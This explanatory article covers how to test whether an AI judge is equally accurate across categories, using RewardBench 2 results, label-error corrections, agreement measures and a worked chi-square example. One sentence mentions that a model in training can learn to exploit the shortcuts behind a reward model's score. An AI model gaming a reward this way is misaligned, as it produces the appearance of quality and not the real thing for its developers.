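# Testing whether an AI judge is equally accurate across categories

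## What an AI judge's accuracy is, and why it may differ by category

An AI judge is a model that evaluates answers, usually from other AI models, in place of people who would be too slow or too expensive to read them all. Developers use judges to train models, pick the best of several drafts, filter data and score benchmarks. Judges make mistakes, so developers compare a judge's verdicts with verdicts they already trust and report how often the two match. A judge can be reliable on mathematics and poor on safety questions without that single percentage showing it. Testing for such differences is statistically difficult because measured accuracies would differ a little between categories even if the judge were equally good at all of them.

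### Reward models and language models that grade

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which stands for the answer's quality. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual way of making one. People or automatic checks first mark which of two answers to a prompt is better. The reward model then gives the two answers scores, a and b, and a formula turns the scores into a predicted chance that the first answer is the better one:

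exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

For instance, scores of 2.1 and 0.7 give a chance of about 80%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and a score of 2.1 means little by itself. Training adjusts the model until the answers that people marked as better tend to get high chances.

The other kind of judge is an ordinary language model asked to grade. It takes written instructions and can write out its reasons before giving a verdict. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) favors this kind. It argues that a reward model reduces complex human preferences to a single opaque number, and that a model in training can learn to exploit the shortcuts behind that number. A language model, by contrast, can apply written criteria that people can read and edit. The paper introduces a judge of this kind, so it is not neutral, but the contrast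 is fair.

Verdicts come in two main forms, which the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) calls pairwise and pointwise. In a pairwise verdict, the judge chooses between two answers. If a prompt asks for 17 times 6 and the answers are 102 and 112, the right choice is 102. In a pointwise verdict, the judge assesses one answer at a time, for example by giving a summary of a news article 7 out of 10. A judge that works this way is a graded judge. Its scores can also be used to choose between two answers, by taking the one that scores higher.

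An item is one thing the judge has to decide. In *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, an item is a prompt with a better and a worse answer. A category is a group of items that the tester chooses before the test, such as items about mathematics, items about safety or items in a particular language. The reference label is the verdict the tester treats as correct, which comes from human raters or from a check such as comparison with a known answer. Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label.

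A judge's accuracy means little without knowing how often random guessing would be correct. Guessing between two answers is correct half the time. Most of Malik and colleagues' items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing is correct only 25% of the time. An accuracy of 45% is therefore well above chance on those items but below chance on pairs.

### What an average hides

Suppose an AI judge correctly decides 475 of 500 pairs of mathematics answers (95%) and 325 of 500 pairs of safety answers (65%). Its overall accuracy is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%, which is 15 percentage points below its accuracy on mathematics and 15 above its accuracy on safety.

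The 80% also depends on the mix of categories in the test set. The same judge would score 89% if four in five items were mathematics, and 71% if four in five were safety. A second judge that gets 80% in both categories would tie with the first on the even mix, score nine points lower on the mathematics-heavy mix, and score nine points higher on the safety-heavy one. Which judge has the higher overall accuracy therefore depends on the test set's mix.

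Real judges' accuracy varies at least this much between categories. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six categories. Factuality items test whether a judge detects false statements. Safety items test whether it can tell which risky requests an answer should have complied with and which it should have refused. In Focus, the wrong answers are off topic because they respond to a slightly altered version of the prompt. Precise Instruction Following adds a checkable requirement, such as answering without the letter u, that only one of the four answers meets. The other two categories are Mathematics and Ties. Questions in Ties have several correct answers and are scored by a special rule.

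The leading judges that Malik and colleagues list include fifteen reward models. Thirteen of the fifteen exceed 90% on Safety, and fourteen exceed 90% on Focus. On precise instruction following, twelve of them fall below 50%, and the best reaches only 66.3%. Three judges from the list, two reward models and Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, show how differently the scores can spread:

| Category | Items | QRM-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | PGRM (reward model) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (language model) |
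|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 37.2 | 50.6 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 95.8 | 92.9 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | 95.4 | 94.2 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | 83.2 | 88.9 | 81.1 |
| Average of the six | | 76.7 | 80.0 | 79.5 |

PGRM scores half a point higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on average, but Gemini leads by almost 16 points on mathematics and trails by almost 14 on Focus. A developer choosing between them for mathematics by average score would pick the worse judge.

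The category mix affects the overall figure here too. The benchmark's overall score is the plain mean of the six category scores, so 160 instruction-following items count as much as 495 Focus items. Excluding Ties, the mean of QRM-Gemma's accuracies in the other five categories is 75.4%, while counting every item equally gives 83.0% from the same verdicts.

Those judges date from 2025, but newer ones are uneven as well. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on five of the categories. With no special guidance, it scored 88.6% on Focus, 70.7% on mathematics, 69.1% on Factuality, 68.0% on Safety and 45.0% on precise instruction following. Precise instruction following was again the weakest category, and Safety, where reward models do very well, was the second weakest.

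### Where the unevenness comes from

Training partly explains why a judge's accuracy differs by category. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of human and automatic preferences and found that one collection helped more with Focus and Safety, the other with Factuality. On mathematics, the choice of data showed no clear trend, and accuracy depended instead on the language model that each reward model started from. Reward models built from a small Qwen model, whose family is strong at mathematics, beat others about ten times their size.

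If a judge can follow instructions, its accuracy can depend on the instructions it gets. Yue and colleagues had a language model study 100 example items per category and write reusable advice on how to judge that category. Given this advice, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 96.4% on Safety and from 45.0% to 76.1% on precise instruction following. The 28-point gain on Safety suggests that the judge had scored low there mostly because it applied a different standard from the benchmark's, rather than because of a fixed limit on its ability.

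Sometimes the items in one category are also harder to judge. An off-topic answer, for example, may be easier to spot than a stray letter u. If so, nearly every judge will do better on Focus, whatever its training.

A judge that is weak in one category is likely to judge poorly when someone uses it for that kind of work. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tests other than RewardBench 2. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 predicted how good its picks were, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be perfect). Its mathematics score predicted the quality of its picks in mathematics and programming especially well.

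### A task on which most judges were near chance

In some categories, almost every AI judge is inaccurate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. A language model wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. That researcher's preference is the reference label.

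The models' accuracies ranged from about 41% to 60%, while guessing would score 50%. The most accurate was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which reached 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. When it chose between two proposals, its accuracy was 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort.

The labels are uncertain, since other researchers' scores agreed with them only 77% of the time. That makes 77% a more sensible yardstick than 100% for the models. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Baig and colleagues do report 150 minutes of reading and discussion for fifteen proposals, which is ten minutes each. More time might have produced different labels, but it is less clear why it would have increased the models' agreement with them.

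Baig and colleagues also found that accuracy differed between categories within their own test. Models were less accurate when both proposals responded to the same prompt, apparently because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so 17 points is about three verdicts for any one model.

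### How far luck can move a figure

A judge's true accuracy on one kind of item is the share it would get right in an endless supply of such items. If that share is 80%, a tester who draws 100 items will see roughly 80 correct verdicts, but seldom exactly 80, and a second draw will usually give a different number. The typical size of this sampling variation, called the standard error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of items. Here it is 4 percentage points, and about 95% of draws land within two standard errors of the true accuracy, between 72% and 88%.

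The same arithmetic applied to 92 coin flips gives a range of about 40% to 60%. Baig and colleagues drew this band on their chart of results, and every model fell inside it except Fable 5, which was narrowly above it. The order of the models within the band may be mostly luck. Some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, so the pairs are not fully independent and the real band is probably wider.

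The more categories a tester compares, the larger the gap that chance alone tends to produce between the best and worst. If a judge's true accuracy were 80% in each of six categories and the tester drew 100 items from each, the best and worst categories would on average differ by about ten points. A reader who saw 85% for the best category and 75% for the worst would naturally look for an explanation, even though the difference was due only to chance.

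A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption being tested. Here, it is that the judge's true accuracy is the same in every category. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as the observed ones if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose a judge gets 83 of 100 items right in one category and 77 of 100 in another. If its true accuracy were 80% in both, a gap of six points or more in either direction would occur about one time in three, so the p-value is about 0.33 and the gap is unremarkable. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

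A test can also miss a real difference. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. If the true accuracies are 85% and 75%, a standard test at the 0.05 level detects the difference only about four times in ten with 100 items in each category, and more than nine times in ten with 400. Finding no difference with 100 items in each category is therefore weak evidence that the judge is equally accurate in both.

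A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in an estimate as a range. It is calculated from the sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Yue and colleagues used 100 items per category to write their advice, which left only 60 for testing precise instruction following. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 45.0% on those 60 items has a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 58%. Its 88.6% on Focus is based on 395 items and has a narrower interval, roughly 85% to 92%.

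This judge is clearly worse at precise instruction following than at Focus, even without a formal test. It scored 70.7% on mathematics and 68.0% on Safety, but the two true accuracies could easily be equal or in the opposite order, because the mathematics figure comes from 83 items and its interval runs from about 61% to 80%. Most results fall between those extremes, such as an eight-point gap between two categories of 150 items each, and the percentages alone don't show whether the difference is real.

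## Deciding what should be equal: outcomes, reference labels and categories

A statistical test of a judge's accuracy only compares counts of right and wrong verdicts. The tester must first decide what counts as right, which labels to trust and how to group the items. A poor choice can create or hide a difference between categories, and no later calculation will reveal the mistake.

### Accuracy or error rates

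Some judges decide whether a single answer is acceptable. They can go wrong in two ways, by rejecting a good answer or by accepting a bad one. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and rejects 85% of bad ones, whatever the category. If g is the share of good answers in a category, the judge's accuracy there is

0.95g + 0.85(1 − g)

The judge's accuracy is 90% in a category where half the answers are good and 94% in one where nine in ten are. With enough items, a test of equal accuracy would detect this four-point difference, even though the judge's error rates on good answers and on bad answers are the same in both categories. A developer who responded by retraining the judge on the "weaker" category would be trying to correct a difference caused by the share of good answers in each category.

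The mix of good and bad answers can also make the worse judge have higher accuracy. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that looked for safety violations in 1,000 answers, of which 83 were violations. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 of the other 917 answers. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy, 89.5% against 84.7%, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 91.7%.

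Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations a judge catches and the share of acceptable answers it passes. It doesn't depend on how common violations are, and Judge A scores 81% on it to Judge B's 75%. That ranking makes sense if the judge is used to compare how often different models break the rules. If one model does so in 15% of its answers and another in 5%, Judge A would report a gap of about six points and Judge B a gap of about five, so A preserves more of the true ten-point difference. B could still be the better choice where false alarms do serious harm, and balanced accuracy would not show this.

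For a judge that passes or fails single answers, it is better to test the two error rates separately if the share of good answers differs between categories, or if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. The tester runs the overall test once on the good answers and once on the bad ones. This also detects a judge that is more lenient in one category but equally accurate in all of them. The drawback is that each test uses fewer answers. A category of 150 answers with 8% violations contains only 12 violations, too few to estimate reliably what share the judge catches. Running two tests also makes a false alarm more likely, so a tester who wants to keep the overall risk near 5% should require a p-value below 0.025 in each.

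Accuracy is usually a sufficient measure when the judge picks the better of two answers. Every pair contains one better and one worse answer, so their proportions are the same in every category. The tester only has to vary the order so that the better answer comes first about half the time.

### Chance levels and unusual scoring

A judge that only guesses is right on 50% of pairs but only 25% of four-answer items. A test that compares a category of pairs with a category of four-answer items will therefore find "uneven accuracy", even though the judge is guessing on both.

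The same problem affects good judges. Suppose a reward model has 90% accuracy on pairs, meaning it scores the right answer above any particular wrong answer 90% of the time. When it must score the right answer above three wrong ones, its accuracy can be anywhere from 70%, if its mistakes all fall on different items, to 90%, if they fall on the same ones.

One common adjustment rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. With accuracy p and chance level c, the adjusted figure is

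(p − c) / (1 − c)

After correction for guessing, an accuracy of 70% on four-answer items and one of 80% on pairs both become 0.6. This correction is fine for a rough comparison, but it assumes that a judge either knows the answer or guesses at random, whereas real judges are often drawn to one particular wrong answer. Giving all the items the same form is safer. The tester can turn each four-answer item into a pair by keeping the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. A reward model has already scored both answers, so it doesn't need to be run again, but a language model that chose among four answers has to judge the new pairs.

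The Ties category of RewardBench 2 is harder to convert. One of its questions, "Name a color of the rainbow", has seven right answers. Malik and colleagues base the Ties score on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. They include the second measure because a judge should not strongly prefer "red" to "green". A Ties score of 81% is therefore not a count of correct verdicts out of 102, so it cannot go into a test that compares those counts. Yue and colleagues left Ties out because it does not fit a format in which the judge picks one answer. Using only the first measure would give a yes or no for each prompt, but the chance level would be tiny, since random scores would put seven right answers above three wrong ones only once in 120 tries.

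Tied scores are a smaller problem. Malik and colleagues also had language models rate each answer from 1 to 10, and the models often gave several answers the same rating. The judge earned half a point if the right answer tied with one other for the top rating, and a third of a point if it tied with two others. About 2% of the item-by-item results on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page are such fractions. The tester can break these ties at random, which makes every outcome either right or wrong and keeps the chance level at 25%.

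Malik and colleagues tried both this rating format and direct choice among the four answers, and reported the results from whichever format each language model did better with. This was deliberately generous to the models. To test for uniform accuracy, the tester should choose one format in advance and use it in every category.

### Wrong reference labels

Reference labels contain mistakes, and some categories have more of them than others. Let a be the judge's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong, and suppose that each item has only two possible verdicts. The judge's verdict matches the label in two cases. Both can be right, which happens with probability a(1 − e) if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the label's. Or both can be wrong, with probability (1 − a)e, because with two possible verdicts two wrong ones must be the same. Adding these gives

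agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A judge whose true accuracy is 90% in two categories will appear 88.4% accurate in the one where 2% of the reference labels are wrong, and 78% accurate in the one where 15% are wrong. The label errors alone produce this gap of more than ten points. Collecting more items doesn't remove the gap and makes the test more likely to detect it.

Error rates this far apart are plausible. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected verdicts from 114 models on seven benchmarks. They flagged items on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the label, because a wrong label would produce that pattern. In RewardBench 2, they flagged 21% of the analyzed items in precise instruction following, 10% in both Factuality and Focus, 9% in mathematics and 7% in Safety. In RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward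 models, the flagged share ranged from 1% in one set of mathematics items to 32% in the hardest set of chat items.

These shares are only estimates of the error rates, because a hard question with a tempting wrong answer can produce the same pattern as a wrong label. Land and Bikel checked their method against labels from a language model, GPT-5.4, which classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabeled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. If the shares are roughly right, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% would score about 72% on precise instruction following and 84% on Safety. The formula changes slightly with four answers, because a wrong judge and a wrong label may pick different ones. Most leading reward models score below 50% on precise instruction following, and wrong labels can explain only part of this, since a perfect judge would still score about 80% if a fifth of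 the labels were wrong.

The labeling method helps explain the differences. For precise instruction following, a program checks whether an answer meets the added requirement. Land and Bikel found that such mechanical rules often favor an answer that follows the letter of a request over one that better serves its purpose. Malik and colleagues checked every mathematics item by hand. For Focus, they checked the method of producing off-topic answers but not every item.

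### Double labelling

The most direct way to compare label quality is to have two people label the same random sample of items in each category without seeing each other's labels. If each person is wrong with probability e and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of the items.

| Share of labels that are wrong | What a judge with 90% true accuracy appears to score | Share of items on which two such raters disagree |
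|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88.4% | 3.9% |
| 7% | 84.4% | 13.0% |
| 15% | 78.0% | 25.5% |

With 100 double-labelled items per category, the tester would expect about four disagreements in the first case and about 26 in the last, a difference that is easy to see. Even 50 items would give about two and 13. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, at least two people labelled 50 items in each of six subsets, and a third settled disagreements where necessary. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) obtained three expert labels for each of its 1,994 items. If three people are each wrong 15% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time.

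If a program or a model made the original labels, they can be checked against the label the two people agree on. Either way, the method misses mistakes that both people make, so it tends to understate the error rate.

Once the tester has an estimate of e, rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy:

a = (agreement − e) / (1 − 2e)

With agreement of 78% and e of 15%, this gives back 90%. But the result is sensitive to e. It would be 87% if e were 12%, and 94% if e were 18%. Adding raters in the categories with poor labels is usually better than correcting for label errors afterward.

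Checking labels with a model is cheaper but less dependable. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of test items from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The audit flagged 450 suspicious pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors among them. Models from at least two of the three companies in the audit confirmed only 118 of these errors, and models from all three confirmed only 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. Using a different checker could therefore make the measured error rate several times larger or smaller.

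In some categories, people disagree because the question has no settled answer. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) measured how well single human raters agreed with the pooled label from all raters, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.74 for a set of summaries and 0.27 for a set of conversations that people had rated for safety. When agreement is as low as 0.27, a judge's "accuracy" probably doesn't mean the same thing as it does in mathematics. The tester can drop disputed items, but should use the same rule in every category, because the items that remain tend to be easier.

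### Labels that depend on the judge

The label-error formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent of errors in the labels. This assumption fails completely if the judge supplied the labels, since the judge would then score 100% in every category. It can also fail in less obvious ways.

Rechecking only the items on which the judge and the label disagree saves people's time, but it can overstate the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge has 90% true accuracy and 15% of the labels are wrong. Out of 1,000 items, it disagrees with the label on 220. In 135 of these the label is wrong, and correcting it turns the item into a success for the judge. On another 15 items the judge and the label are both wrong, but they agree, so nobody rechecks these items and they still count as successes. The judge's measured accuracy is then 91.5%. With 2% wrong labels it would be 90.2%, so the bias differs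 between categories whose labels have different error rates. Rechecking a random sample, whatever the judge's verdict, avoids this bias.

Labels from other models carry a similar risk, because related models can make the same mistakes. In RewardBench 2, GPT-4o labeled the Factuality answers as accurate or inaccurate. Malik and colleagues then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which answer in each item was the most accurate, and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. A judge from either model family might have an advantage in this category only. But this advantage isn't guaranteed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3% on the finished Factuality items, presumably because the benchmark's grading instructions differed from those used for filtering.

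*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for judging the work of AI agents, used three models to score each attempt. None of the three had produced any of the attempts, so they couldn't favor their own work. Two people also independently checked a sample drawn from every type of task. The labels would still be unfair for testing a judge that is one of the three models, so a tester should leave such judges out.

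A judge may also have learned a benchmark's mistakes. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring reward model on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the suspected wrong labels on preference benchmarks, while other reward models agreed with 38%. The Skywork model's developers may have trained it on data that overlaps with the benchmarks or tuned it to do well on them. The training data is not public, so Land and Bikel could not tell which.

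The extra agreement would matter most where wrong labels are most common. If the 40-point difference held in precise instruction following, where Land and Bikel flagged about a fifth of the items, it would account for roughly eight points of the model's 66.3%.

### Fixing the categories in advance

The tester should choose the categories before seeing any verdicts. Mistakes can cluster by chance, so someone who looks through a judge's mistakes first may notice that many involve, say, long prompts or legal questions, and make a category out of a coincidence. If a judge were equally accurate on everything and a tester tried 20 unrelated ways of dividing the items, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one gave a p-value below 0.05. A pattern found this way can still be real, but testing it requires new items.

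It also matters how the categories are defined. If "hard items" are the ones the judge got wrong, its accuracy on them will be low by definition. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues sorted prompts by subject before generating the answers, so no verdict could have influenced the sorting. Some subjects may still be harder to judge than others.

Each item should belong to only one category, and the categories should be as narrow as the decision requires. If a developer will use a judge to screen both financial advice and threats of violence, a single "safety" category could hide the difference in accuracy that matters most. But each extra category leaves fewer items in the others, which makes real differences harder to detect.

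### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

Because reliable labels are expensive, evaluators may ask several AI judges the same questions and treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such agreement varies, without reference labels. Six language models judged answers written by GPT-4o-Mini, 300 of them to questions about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 to questions about violence, crime and similar harms. The judges replied yes or no on six criteria, such as whether the answer was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it refused the request. The researchers then repeated the test with translations into five other languages.

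The table gives the English results. "Same verdict" is how often the judges agreed. Alpha (Krippendorff's alpha) adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Criterion | Advice: same verdict | Advice: alpha | Violence: same verdict | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
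| Refusal | 100% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Warnings | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

On helpfulness, the judges agreed 90% of the time in both groups, but alpha was 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for violence. When nearly every answer gets the same verdict, judges will often agree even if they can't tell good answers from bad. Two judges that each gave "yes" to a random 90% of answers would agree 82% of the time.

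The low alpha for the safety of advice seems to come largely from one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges mostly called it safe. If five judges always said "safe" and a sixth always said "unsafe", pairs of judges would match 67% of the time and alpha would be about −0.2, close to what Vishnubhotla and colleagues found. Without reference labels, we can't tell whether Haiku was the least or the most accurate of the six.

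High agreement is just as hard to interpret. Two judges that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions can agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of them, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. *AMA-Bench* handles this well by reporting its judge's accuracy against human labels (92.7%) separately from its agreement with GPT-5.4 (92.8%). The two figures happen to be almost equal, but agreement with GPT-5.4 does not measure the judge's accuracy.

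Disagreement does put a lower limit on error. If two judges give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. Pairs of judges disagreed about the safety of 26% of the advice answers, so the six judges' average error rate on those answers must be at least 13%. For the violence answers, the minimum is 4%. The true error rates could be much higher in either group, and if the judges made enough of the same mistakes on the violence answers, they could even be less accurate on those than on the advice answers.

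## The chi-square test, step by step

The chi-square test compares the counts of a judge's right and wrong verdicts in each category with the counts a tester would expect if the judge were equally accurate in all of them. It combines the differences into one statistic with one p-value, however many categories there are, so the tester runs it as an overall test before comparing any two categories.

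Suppose a tester gives an AI judge 800 pairs of answers, 200 in each of four categories. The judge picks the better answer in 176 pairs on factual questions, 168 in mathematics, 170 in safety and 154 in instruction following. Its overall accuracy is 668 out of 800, or 83.5%, and its accuracy by category ranges from 77% to 88%.

### Computing the statistic

The null hypothesis is that the judge's true accuracy is the same in all four categories. The best estimate of that shared accuracy is 83.5%, so the tester should expect 0.835 × 200 = 167 correct verdicts and 33 wrong ones in each category. If the categories had different sizes, the tester would multiply each size by 83.5%.

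The table of results has eight counts, one of correct verdicts and one of errors for each category. For each count, the tester subtracts the expected number, squares the difference and divides by the expected number. The sum of the eight results is the chi-square statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

| Category | Correct (expected 167) | Wrong (expected 33) | Added by correct verdicts | Added by errors | Total added |
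|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 176 | 24 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 2.94 |
| Mathematics | 168 | 32 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Safety | 170 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Instruction following | 154 | 46 | 1.01 | 5.12 | 6.13 |
| All four | 668 | 132 | 1.56 | 7.88 | 9.44 |

In instruction following, the judge made 13 more errors and gave 13 fewer correct verdicts than expected. The errors add five times as much to the statistic as the correct verdicts do, because the test divides each squared difference by the expected count, which is 33 for errors and 167 for correct verdicts.

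If the judge's observed accuracy were identical in every category, the statistic would be 0. With four categories and equal true accuracies, it averages 3 and exceeds 7.81 in 5% of samples. A value of 9.44 or more occurs about 2.4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.024. A tester using the conventional threshold of 0.05 would reject the hypothesis that the judge is equally accurate in all four categories.

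### Why the statistic follows a chi-square distribution

If the judge's true accuracy is p, its number of correct verdicts in a category of 200 varies around 200p with a variance of 200p(1 − p). The distribution is close to a normal curve, the familiar bell shape. Let d be the difference between the observed number and 200p. Dividing d by the square root of the variance gives a standard normal variable, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The two terms that a category adds to the statistic are together the square of this variable, because

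d² / 200p + d² / 200(1 − p) = d² / 200p(1 − p)

A chi-square distribution is the distribution of a sum of squares of independent standard normal variables. The number of variables is its degrees of freedom. If the tester knew p, the statistic would be a sum of four squares, one per category, and would have four degrees of freedom.

In practice the tester estimates p from the same 800 verdicts, which forces the four differences to add up to zero (9 + 1 + 3 − 13 = 0). Any three of them determine the fourth, so three degrees of freedom remain. In general, the number of degrees of freedom is one less than the number of categories.

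The average of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the statistic would average about 3 if the judge were equally accurate in every category. The observed value, 9.44, is about 3.1 times that. When the categories are the same size, this means the variance of the judge's four accuracies is about three times what sampling alone would produce on average.

Statisticians once disagreed about the degrees of freedom. Pearson (1900) introduced the statistic in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*, but argued that estimating the expected counts from the sample made no practical difference. By that reasoning, a table with eight counts has seven degrees of freedom, and the p-value in the example would be 0.22. Stigler (2008) recounts in *Karl Pearson's Theoretical Errors and the Advances They Inspired* that the mistake went unnoticed until 1915,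 when the statisticians Major Greenwood and Udny Yule found that the test gave a different result from a direct comparison of two proportions.

Fisher (1922), in *On the Interpretation of χ² from Contingency Tables*, resolved the puzzle by showing that a table with r rows and c columns has (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom. A table with two rows and four columns therefore has three. With this correction, the chi-square test on two categories is identical to comparing two proportions.

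### Choosing the category sizes or leaving them to chance

The tester in the example fixed the sample at 200 items per category. Statisticians call a test with this design a test of homogeneity. Engineers use it to compare the proportion of defective parts across factories or production runs, as in *Do all the processes have the same proportion of defectives?*, a page in the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency. Here, the judge's errors take the place of the defective parts.

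The tester could instead draw 800 items at random from everything users ask and sort them into categories afterward. This is a test of independence, because the null hypothesis is that an item's category is unrelated to whether the judge gets it right. Habing (2016) notes in *Chi-Square Test for Homogeneity* that this design is easy to recognize because the tester knows the total number of items in advance but not the number in each category. The calculation is the same in both designs, according to course notes from Penn State.

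A random sample also shows how common each category is, and its overall accuracy estimates how often the judge is right in actual use. If the tester chose the category sizes, the overall accuracy of 83.5% applies only to an even mix of categories.

A random sample also leaves few items in rare categories. A category that makes up 2% of requests would have about 16 items in a sample of 800, too few to estimate the judge's accuracy there precisely. When testing for uniform accuracy, it is usually better to choose how many items to sample from each category. The tester can reweight the results afterward if the real mix is known.

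### Independent items and enough errors

The calculation assumes the items are independent, meaning a mistake on one does not make a mistake on another more or less likely. The University of Wisconsin's *Biocore Statistics Primer* calls this the key assumption. Several pairs built from one prompt would violate this assumption, and the p-value would usually be too small.

The normal curve is also a poor approximation when the expected counts are small. The usual rule goes back to Cochran's *The χ2 Test of Goodness of Fit* (1952) and a follow-up paper in 1954. In its common form, at least 80% of the expected counts should be 5 or more, and none should be below 1. The rule applies to the expected counts, so observing only two errors in one category is not a problem in itself. Cochran acknowledged that 5 seemed arbitrary, according to teaching notes from the University of Vermont.

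Cochran's rule has held up well. Kroonenberg and Verbeek (2018), in *The Tale of Cochran's Rule*, checked it on 1.3 million tables by calculating how often chance alone would produce a statistic above the 0.05 threshold. Cochran accepted rates between 4% and 6%. Tables with two rows and four or five columns generally stayed within those limits if they met the rule. Tables with two rows and three columns needed wider limits, 3% to 7%, so an exact calculation is the better choice for a test with three categories, as Kroonenberg and Verbeek recommend.

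An accurate judge can have plenty of correct verdicts in each category but too few expected errors. The rule requires at least 5 expected errors per category, and with four categories of equal size, the expected number is the same in each. A judge with 97.5% accuracy therefore needs 200 items per category, and a judge with 99% accuracy needs 500.

Dividing the errors among many categories makes the shortage worse. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge decided whether each of ten required elements was present in each of 180 answers. Only 85 of the 1,800 verdicts were wrong. The elements came from 130 checklist lines, and the errors look uneven across them, with five lines accounting for 25 errors. But the average is 0.65 errors per line, which is far too low for a chi-square test across all 130 lines to meet the rule.

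### Exact and permutation tests

When errors are scarce, the tester can calculate the p-value without the normal approximation. Suppose a different judge makes 0, 0, 1 and 4 errors in four categories of 50 items each. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%, and the expected number of errors is 1.25 per category. The chi-square statistic is 8.82, which would give a p-value of 0.032 under the approximation.

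An exact test fixes the total at five errors and considers every way of distributing them among the categories. Of the 56 ways, 16 give a statistic of at least 8.82. These have either all five errors in one category or four in one and one in another. If the judge were equally accurate in every category, the combined probability of these 16 outcomes would be 0.058. This is the exact p-value, so the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

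The exact test also has a weakness with so few errors. Its p-value falls below 0.05 only when all five errors are in one category, which would happen by chance only 0.3% of the time. The false alarm rate is therefore 0.3% instead of the intended 5%, so the test will miss many real differences. Testing the judge on more items would help more than changing the calculation.

Statisticians also disagree about whether a test should treat the number of errors as given, since nobody fixes it in advance. Kroonenberg and Verbeek prefer to treat it as given, but say exact tests are rarely necessary when the study's design leaves some of the totals to chance. They also warn that categories of equal size can make the chi-square approximation less accurate, because many tables then give the same statistic. In the example with 800 items, however, there are 400,995 ways to distribute the 132 errors, and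 the possible values of the statistic are only about 0.07 apart, so the exact p-value is very close to 0.024.

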